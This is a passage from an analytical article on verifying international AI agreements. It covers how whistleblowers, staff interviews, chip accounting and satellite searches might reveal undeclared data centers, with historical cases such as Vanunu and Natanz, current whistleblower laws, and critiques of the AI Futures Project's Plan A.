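| AI researchers and engineers | The size and purpose of a training run | Where the chips are, if they work remotely |
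| Managers and officials who planned the violation | That the operator left the site off the list on purpose | Very little |

Only the last group is sure to know that the site is missing from the declaration. An electrician who installs a 30-megawatt power supply has done an ordinary job, and if the list of declared sites is confidential, she can't check whether the address is on it. Inspectors have the list, so they could learn about the site from an electrician who suspects nothing and just mentions that she worked there.

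Hiding a site more carefully can increase the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an operator who builds underwater to hide from satellites and then has to hire one of the few companies that have done this before.

Large AI projects also involve many staff. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues think people might still build and maintain the sites. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI engineering systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An operator could remove this behavior, but whoever removed it would be another potential whistleblower.

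### A channel that the state can't block

Baker and colleagues designed their whistleblower program on the assumption that a state might intercept reports and punish the people who make them. Encrypted messages and anonymous browsing tools protect a report as it crosses the internet, but they don't help an employee who is in view of a security camera or using a computer the state has tampered with.

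The employees would therefore visit a building that the verifier physically controls, such as a small office near their workplace. The state would have to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed.

A dishonest state could send impostors to the interviews or leave out employees who know too much. The verifier could look up people's publications and social media, test whether they know what their job requires, and compare the size of the group with the usual staffing for such work. Anyone in the group could also report the deception.

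Whistleblowers and staff interviews are better for detecting secret computing at a declared site than for finding an undeclared site. An operator who leaves a facility off its list will also leave the facility's staff off the list of visitors. To reach people who know about the facility, the program would have to include construction firms, equipment suppliers and chip sellers. It couldn't include all their employees, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 each. Baker and colleagues think that ordinary anonymous channels may be good enough for people the state isn't watching closely, and most electricians are probably in that group.

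The parties would keep the program narrow by agreeing in advance on which violations employees may report and which questions the verifier may ask. Employees could share models, data or code only through a system that keeps that material confidential. This restriction would hardly matter for reports of a hidden site, because an address and a rough chip count are enough to justify further investigation.

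Employees could also check declarations related to their own work. In Baker and colleagues' low-tech version, an employee reads the declarations on a computer in a room with one representative from each side, neither of whom can see the screen. An electrician could use the same arrangement to check whether a confidential list of sites includes the buildings she has worked in.

Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helps it collect. It awarded $600 million in 2023, which implies at least $2 billion in fines. A treaty agency would have no comparable fines to share unless governments let it impose them, so the parties would probably have to pay for the rewards themselves. Baker and colleagues also suggest training and public statements by political and industry leaders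 that reporting violations is legitimate.

Money would be little use to a whistleblower in prison, so the program would also need to offer asylum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes asylum guarantees too, and rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible, with a setup time of less than a year. That estimate is for how quickly governments could start a program, and people would still have to trust it. Asylum would be least attractive to employees whose families couldn't leave with them.

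Rewards also give people a reason to invent allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the allegation. Some reports would still be honest mistakes. If one in a thousand employees at a company of 100,000 filed a mistaken report each year, inspectors would have 100 reports to check from that company alone, five times the number of challenge inspections that MIRI's draft allows in a whole country. Inspectors could dismiss many in minutes because the site was on the confidential list, and check others against sales and electricity records before traveling.

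### What interviews can reveal

Staff interviews can reveal a violation even if no one blows the whistle, because an interviewee may give it away by accident. Suppose inspectors separately ask ten technicians where else they have worked in the past year, who delivers their spare parts and how many racks they look after. If two of them mention an undeclared building, or their answers don't match the operator's records, the inspectors have a lead. The technicians could agree on a story beforehand, but they would have to guess which details the inspectors would ask about.

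Staff interviews have a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where Baker notes that the IAEA has wide authority under the Additional Protocol to interview people involved in a state's nuclear program. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviewing people in neutral locations and guaranteeing their safety. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, as in the whistleblower program. They mention that a national verification office could make interviewers easier to trust by hiring them from third countries.

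Interviews would also let whistleblowers talk to foreign inspectors without attracting attention by asking for a meeting, because everyone else would be interviewed too.

Baker and colleagues nevertheless call the effectiveness of interviews unclear, because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. A state can choose loyal people, rehearse their answers with them and keep everyone else ignorant. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Inspectors could also interview hundreds of honest people who have never heard of the factory if the state decides whom they may meet.

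### How likely is at least one report?

A simple model shows why secrets that many people share seem hard to keep. Let

- n be the number of people who know about the site
- q be the chance that any one of them reports it in a given year
- t be the number of years

If each person decides independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

If 500 people each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting the facility, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 5,000 people, it would be above 99.9 percent. But an operator can make the real chance much lower in several ways.

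| Situation | Chance of a report |
|---|---|
| 500 people who decide independently, over two years | 63% |
| The same, but only 50 know enough to report anything useful | 10% |
| The same 500 jobs, after the operator screens for loyalty | 10% |
| An even chance that fear silences everyone | 43% |
| 500 people who decide independently, over three months | 12% |

The second row describes compartmentalization. If the operator tells most staff that the factory is a declared site or a bitcoin mine, only a few of them know there is anything to report.

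The third row assumes that some people are more likely to report than others. Suppose one person in ten has a 1 percent yearly chance of reporting and the others never would. The average is still 0.1 percent, and a random group of 500 would include about 50 potential whistleblowers. If the operator uses background checks to exclude nine-tenths of them and hires people who would never report instead, only five are left. A state running a secret project will choose its staff carefully, so an average from ordinary workplaces would be misleading.

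Fear is a different problem because it can affect everyone at once. The fourth row assumes a 50 percent chance that the state frightens all its staff into silence. If it doesn't, each person has a 0.2 percent yearly chance of reporting, so the average is again 0.1 percent. The chance of a report therefore can't rise above 50 percent, however many people know about the site. An arrest could frighten staff into silence, while a whistleblower who escaped safely and collected a reward might encourage others to report.

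The last row is included because a report can come too late, since the factory would need only about three months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The people who convert the building would know about it earlier, so a report from them would give inspectors more time, provided they realize that the conversion matters.

### Vanunu and longer-kept secrets

Nobody has measured the yearly chance that someone reports a secret of this kind, so the 0.1 percent figure is an assumption. Historical cases give a rough idea of whether it is reasonable.

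Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona for about nine years, until 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there, including pictures of an underground plutonium plant that American visitors had failed to find in the 1960s. He gave them to *The Sunday Times*, a British newspaper, which published his account in October 1986 after outside experts examined the evidence. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

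Vanunu, a single technician with a camera, revealed what official visits had missed. But about 150 people reportedly had access to the plant, which had been running for some 20 years, and his was the only such public report. If 150 was typical, that is one report in about 3,000 person-years, or 0.03 percent per person per year. At that rate, 500 people would have a 28 percent chance of producing at least one report within two years.

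Other secrets lasted longer with far more people involved. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons program behind a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, put its staff at about 30,000. Western governments had suspicions, but no senior insider described the program to them until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, some 15 years after it began. His was one known report of this kind in perhaps 450,000 person-years of work. Even if only a tenth of the staff understood what their work was for, the rate among those who did would imply only about a 2 percent chance of such a report from a group of 500 people over two years.

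Secrets can also leak without the public finding out. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center in the Second World War, and most of the British public didn't learn about their work until the 1970s. But one of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

As with hidden nuclear facilities, the calculation leaves out the secrets that nobody has revealed, and including them would lower the rates further. On the other hand, neither Vanunu nor Pasechnik had an official channel, a reward scheme or regular meetings with inspectors, so a good program could raise the rate. But there is little evidence about how much it would help in a state that punishes informants severely, and 63 percent looks too optimistic for such a state.

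### Who revealed Natanz?

People often cite the discovery of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz as a success for whistleblowers. On August 14, 2002, a spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, said at a Washington press conference that Iran was building two secret nuclear facilities, at Natanz and Arak. He also described front companies buying equipment for them, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance*, a 2012 case study. Iran later acknowledged both sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) credited the group with blowing the whistle.

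Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He cites a December 2002 news report that American analysts had suspected the sites for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing information. According to the same report, the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates around mid-2002, before the press conference. The exiles also misidentified Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. Lewis believes someone leaked the American findings to them.

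John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, later said that opponents of the regime inside Iran had revealed the program. Lewis (2007) replied in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* with the same timeline and pointed out that Negroponte had not held that post in 2002. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence gave the NCRI its evidence.

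Lewis's timeline is more specific than the competing accounts, though much of it rests on anonymous officials. If he is right, Natanz is poor evidence that people who work at a hidden site will report it. An insider may still have helped. Lewis cites a book in which the journalist Ron Suskind reports that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, to identify the network's customers. The equivalent for AI chips would be a reseller's employee, who might know about several hidden sites without having visited any.

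The same exile group's claims also show why inspectors have to check tips. Kerr, in *Exiles and Iran Intel*, questions the group's accuracy, citing its claim that an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, was a secret nuclear site. IAEA inspectors visited three locations there and saw no enrichment work. An AI inspectorate would often not know whether a tip came from a worker, a political opponent or a rival's intelligence service, but it could still check details such as an address or a serial number.

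### Where could someone report a hidden site today?

As of late 2026, no international channel exists for reporting undeclared AI chips, because no treaty requires states to declare them. Some national and European channels exist or may open soon, but lawmakers designed them for other problems.

| Channel | Latest known status | Would it cover an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Rarely |
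| The EU AI Office's reporting tool | Open since November 2025 | Only if the operator also broke the EU's AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Before Congress in August 2026 | Possibly, if the site posed a serious danger |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (US) | Passed by the Senate; before the House in June 2026 | Yes, if the chips got there illegally |

California's SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for addressing the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An electrician or a chip seller's accountant would not qualify. Employees who do qualify are protected only if they report a breach of SB 53 or a danger that could become catastrophic, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its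 First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarizes as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An undeclared data center would rarely meet that standard.

The EU tool accepts anonymous reports of suspected violations of the AI Act. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting such violations, including people who work for contractors and suppliers. The AI Act doesn't require companies to list their chips, but it does require them to notify the European Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and offer it in the EU. The converted factory could reach that amount in about two days at its rated speed, so someone might have a violation to report if they knew about the training run, but not if they knew only about the building.

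In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI company employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An amendment to the annual defense bill, introduced in June 2026, would extend nearly identical protections to contractors, who do much of the work of building data centers. Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposals a good first step but say they don't yet cover all the ways AI companies keep insiders quiet. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Whether a secret data center counts as a substantial and specific danger would depend on what the employee knew about its use.

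The Stop Stealing our Chips Act comes closest to paying people for reports of hidden chips. It would reward those who report export violations to the Commerce Department's export control bureau. IAPS's *Issue Brief* explains that penalties on violators would fund the program, which is modeled on the SEC's whistleblower program. The SEC's program has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and in June it was still pending in the House. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

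As an example of the kind of violation the bill targets, Lawfare cites chips made by TSMC that ended up with Huawei in breach of American export rules. The authorities found out only after an outside research firm, TechInsights, examined a Huawei chip. By then millions of chips had gone to China. A reward might have exposed the case sooner, if anyone inside the companies involved knew where the chips were going. The bill would also cover smuggled chips in a secret data center, but not chips an American company had bought legally and installed in a factory in Ohio.

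Governments could close part of this gap by making it illegal to leave a large group of chips off a declaration, without writing another whistleblower law. Most American state whistleblower laws already protect people who report violations of the law, as Sayidali and colleagues note, but this omission is not yet a violation. If it were, some existing protections would apply to the technicians and purchasing clerks who know about a hidden site. That would help against a company that hides chips from its own government. If the government itself is hiding them, its employees need to be able to report to a body that it doesn't control.

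## How sure could anyone be that nothing large is missing?

Inspectors can confirm that a declared data center exists, but they can't directly observe the absence of undeclared ones. They can only search and, if they find nothing, estimate how likely the search was to find a hidden site. That likelihood depends on the site's size, so a claim that nothing is missing is meaningful only if it specifies a size. If the search would almost certainly have found a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, finding nothing is good evidence that no site of that size exists. If it would usually have missed a site with 5,000, finding nothing is only weak evidence that no site that small exists.

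### Combining three searches

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a hidden data center of a certain size. It has three ways to look for one. Chip accounting would reveal such a site 50 percent of the time, satellite images 40 percent and reports from staff 30 percent. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.) If the three methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the site is

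0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Let h be the probability of a hidden site before the search and m the chance that the search misses it. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

h × m / (h × m + 1 − h)

With h = 0.1 and m = 0.21, the chance that a country has a hidden site even though the searches found nothing is about 2.3 percent. Among 1,000 equally suspicious countries, 100 would have a hidden site, and the searches would miss 21 of those. The searches would also find nothing in the 900 countries without a hidden site, so 21 of the 921 countries where they found nothing would have one.

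This is a good result for three mediocre methods, since the best of them alone would have lowered the suspicion only to 5.3 percent. But the result also depends on how suspicious a government was before the searches, which is a political judgment. A government that began at 1 percent would end at 0.2 percent, while one that began at 50 percent would still think there was a 17 percent chance of a secret AI project. Two rivals who accept the same search findings could therefore differ on whether to be reassured.

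### When the searches share a weakness

The calculation is too optimistic if one obstacle can defeat all three methods. For example, a government might falsify its customs records, disguise the building and frighten the staff as part of one secret project. A government that is good at one of these is probably good at the others.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the rival can block everything. To keep the comparison fair, suppose each method still finds the same share of sites on average, so that when nothing is blocked the three methods find 83, 67 and 50 percent. Together they now miss

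0.4 + 0.6 × (0.167 × 0.333 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42

That is twice as many as before. The table starts from a suspicion of 10 percent and shows what happens as the government adds methods. The fourth method finds 50 percent of sites on average.

| Methods used | Missed, if independent | Remaining suspicion | Missed, with a shared weakness | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | 50% | 5.3% | 50% | 5.3% |
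| Plus satellites | 30% | 3.2% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Plus staff reports | 21% | 2.3% | 42% | 4.4% |
| Plus a fourth method | 10.5% | 1.2% | 40% | 4.3% |

Because of the shared weakness, the last three methods together achieve very little, and adding more like them could not bring the misses below 40 percent. A fourth method that the rival couldn't block would be much more useful. If it found half of the sites whether or not the others were blocked, it would cut the misses from 42 to 21 percent. Checking a foreign chip seller's records might be such a method, provided the rival had bought its chips from that seller.

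Several detection methods also share a weakness against small facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less public attention, so they leave fewer documents and potential informants. Tips therefore become scarcer at about the same size at which satellites can no longer detect a facility. An operator who splits one large site into six makes each one harder to find by several methods, although investigators then have six chances to find a site instead of one.

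Repeating a search doesn't necessarily help. If analysts can't distinguish a converted factory from an ordinary one this year, they will probably make the same mistake next year with a new photograph. But each year brings new chances that staff will report a hidden facility, because people change jobs, quarrel with their employers or move abroad.

### What experts have concluded

Baker's 2023 study described five layers of defense, and Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ones in 2025, but not all of these would help detect hidden sites. Of the six, one consists of security features built into chips, two are monitoring devices attached to chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. The first three work only where inspectors have access to the chips. Apart from tracking chips from the factory, detecting a hidden site would therefore depend on the last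 three, and a state that terrified its workforce could weaken all of those together.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: supervising known chips, bringing new chips under supervision and finding hidden ones. As dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, partly because the other two tasks have a fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a known data center is doing, they can have its power cut off. If they can't track new chips, governments can halt production. There is no similar fallback for hidden chips, because a site has to be found before it can be switched off.

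The two studies are compatible, since a scheme can have many good defenses and still be weak at one task. But Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion is a technical judgment that doesn't cover legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also say the uncertainty about deliberately concealed sites is large.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, considers a well-run Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal and faces competent American enforcement. Plan A estimates that this effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent confidence interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or fifty converted factories.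 The median doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project similarly estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that their owners could declare. This doesn't mean anyone has found them all. Governments with access to sales records could probably locate many more than outside researchers have, but how many more is still a matter of opinion.

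### A test from the smuggling trade

Chip smuggling to China offers one of the few chances to compare what investigators have documented with what probably happened. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. It estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million were smuggled to China in total, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000.

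If the median is right, the documented cases are less than half of the total. Across the whole interval, they could be from about a fifth to nearly all of it. So the detection rate is uncertain by a factor of about five, even for a trade that prosecutors and journalists have investigated for years.

By these figures, smuggled chips made up roughly 1.4 to 8 percent of the world total, which was about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even the bottom of that range is about as high as the top of Plan A's range for a hidden project. The two ranges measure different things, because smuggled chips are hidden from American export officials, but many may be in ordinary commercial data centers that the Chinese government could find and declare. Plan A's estimate therefore depends on China declaring most of its smuggled chips, or on investigators tracing them.

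A government could estimate detection rates better by testing a search team than by asking experts. It could secretly set up a few test sites on its own territory, or add the electricity use and purchases of fictitious sites to real records, and count how many the team found. Parshall did a small version of this with simulated loads on electricity meters. Such tests would be less informative about a foreign state that controls the records, but they would replace some of the invented numbers.

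### How much could an agreement tolerate?

No search will completely rule out a hidden site, so governments have to decide how much undeclared computing power they could accept. One approach is to compare that amount with what other countries run openly.

Plan A considers a covert Chinese program under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply its power without using the public grid. In the branch of its scenario with a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At their rated speed, these could repeat Grok 4's training computation in about six days. But the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 in the scenario, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. The open projects therefore have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the hidden one.

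Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The two governments therefore have to get what they want from the agreement before the hidden project catches up. In the scenario, they are confident by 2040 that no such project exists, partly because of better lie detectors, which Baker and colleagues advise against developing.

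The same 500,000 H100-equivalents would be much more dangerous under an agreement that shut down large-scale AI development, since the hidden project might then be the most powerful in the world. In one exchange about Plan A, a participant said that a covert project with just 100,000 chips might give a strategic advantage after a shutdown but not under Plan A. Less cheating is therefore enough to undermine a stricter agreement. Other participants replied that governments willing to dismantle the chip industry would be so afraid of AI that they probably wouldn't want a secret project.

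A second approach is to ask how long a hidden site could run before someone found it. Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in four proposed agreements. MIRI's draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. The table shows how many hidden H100-equivalents could reach each limit before discovery, running at their rated speed without interruption.

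| Training limit | Found after three months | Found after one year | Found after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 | 16 | 5 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 640 | 160 | 53 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 64,000 | 16,000 | 5,300 |

At half the rated speed, which is more realistic, all these numbers would double. Even then, only the last row contains sites that satellites have a good chance of finding. The converted factory, with 30,000 H100-equivalents, would pass the lowest limit in less than five hours and the highest in a little over six months. An agreement with a low limit therefore has to rely mainly on keeping chips out of hidden sites.

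A training run could break a limit without creating a dangerous AI, though. Grok 4's training was about 500 times larger than MIRI's draft would allow, so one secret run slightly above the limit wouldn't achieve anything companies couldn't already do. Governments might tolerate more hidden chips than the table suggests, provided they found the chips before the operator could use them for much larger runs or many experiments.

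The chance of finding a site depends heavily on how much time is available. If the three independent methods in the earlier example had a 79 percent chance of finding a site within a year, and that chance was spread evenly over time, they would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it in the first three months. The factory would need about that long for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

### Better algorithms shrink the margin

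The amount of undeclared computing power that can be tolerated also shrinks as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous project needs a million H100-equivalents when an agreement begins, and investigators can reliably find sites with 10,000 or more. That gives them a hundredfold margin. If the computing power needed fell threefold every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the margin would be gone in a little over four years. If governments slowed the decline to a factor of 1.5 a year, the margin would last more than eleven years.

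Plan A would restrict research into more powerful algorithms to slow the decline, while allowing the number of supervised chips to grow. The reasoning is that a new algorithm can spread to a hidden project, but a new chip in a supervised data center can't. Hidden chips also matter less as the number of supervised chips grows.

Some readers would prefer to limit chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested restricting computing power heavily so that algorithms improve only slowly, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Chip limits are probably easier to enforce than limits on research, as one participant in a later discussion of Plan A noted. But with chip limits, the open projects would have a smaller lead over a hidden one, and each improvement in algorithms could help the hidden project too.

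A discovery that made AI software much more efficient could also make the ratio between open and hidden computing power less relevant. One reader of the plan used an estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have enough raw speed for more than a million brains. Nobody knows how to write software that efficient, but if someone learned how, a hidden stock that is tiny compared with the world total might still be large enough to matter.

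In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence. Each could then run it secretly on a modest number of chips. The agreement would survive only if both governments feared losing control of the AI so much that they refused to run it, even though each knew the other could. That would require much more conviction than signing an agreement that inspectors can check. The commenter who had proposed restricting publication replied that the restrictions would still gain time, but was very pessimistic about what would follow such a discovery.

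### Does Plan A still depend on trust?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim by Plan A's supporters that the deal is "trustless". They mean that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Friedman argues that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and agree on what counts as evidence. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track, yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to nearly complete chip accounting in about three years.

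Plan A partly answers the point about declarations, because investigators would compare what each government declares with sellers' records. It also assumes that some cheating will succeed and examines whether the hidden chips would be enough to matter. This is a sensible way to plan for an untrustworthy partner, but the argument still depends on the estimate of how many chips could be hidden. If investigators accounted for 95 percent of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario instead of 98.5 percent, up to 10 million could be hidden, twenty times as many as in the covert-project branch.

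Friedman's objection about timing is harder to answer, since good sales records won't help if the people and equipment to check them aren't ready. Friedman would begin with narrower obligations, such as requiring governments to notify each other about large sites and allow limited access to declared civilian data centers. That would give governments time to test the system, but little assurance about hidden sites in the early years.

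### Who decides what a warning means?

Most of the evidence would be ambiguous. Megaspeed's gap of about 50,000 chips, for example, could have been due to smuggling, storage or poor records. Under an AI agreement, someone would have to decide which explanation to believe and how to respond.

Suppose a gap of this kind is five times as likely if a country is hiding a data center as if it isn't. A government that previously saw a 2 percent chance of a hidden site should raise its estimate to about 9 percent. A more suspicious government that started at 30 percent should rise to about 68 percent. The first might ask for delivery papers and the second might prepare to retaliate, even though both had read the same report correctly.

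Under Plan A, a mistake could be very harmful because of what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal began. This could be done with kill switches, or by building new American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a war.

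*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, argues that this threat is less stable than nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but recognizing a dangerous advance in AI would depend more on the judgment of experts, who often disagree. Evidence of a hidden data center could be just as contentious. The critic also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they end in destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents resolve a disagreement about a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other.

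One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author added that open research and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments reluctant to sign, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies in exchange for protection against an uncertain one.

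The critic seems right that this is a gap in the plan, though negotiators could partly fill it by agreeing in advance that weak evidence leads only to mild responses. A 9 percent suspicion is enough to justify asking for a company's delivery papers, and a 68 percent suspicion would justify a challenge inspection. Neither is nearly enough to justify destroying a data center. Each step would also produce new evidence, so the two governments' estimates should move closer together before either did anything irreversible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these questions out of their study, which ends when someone detects a violation.
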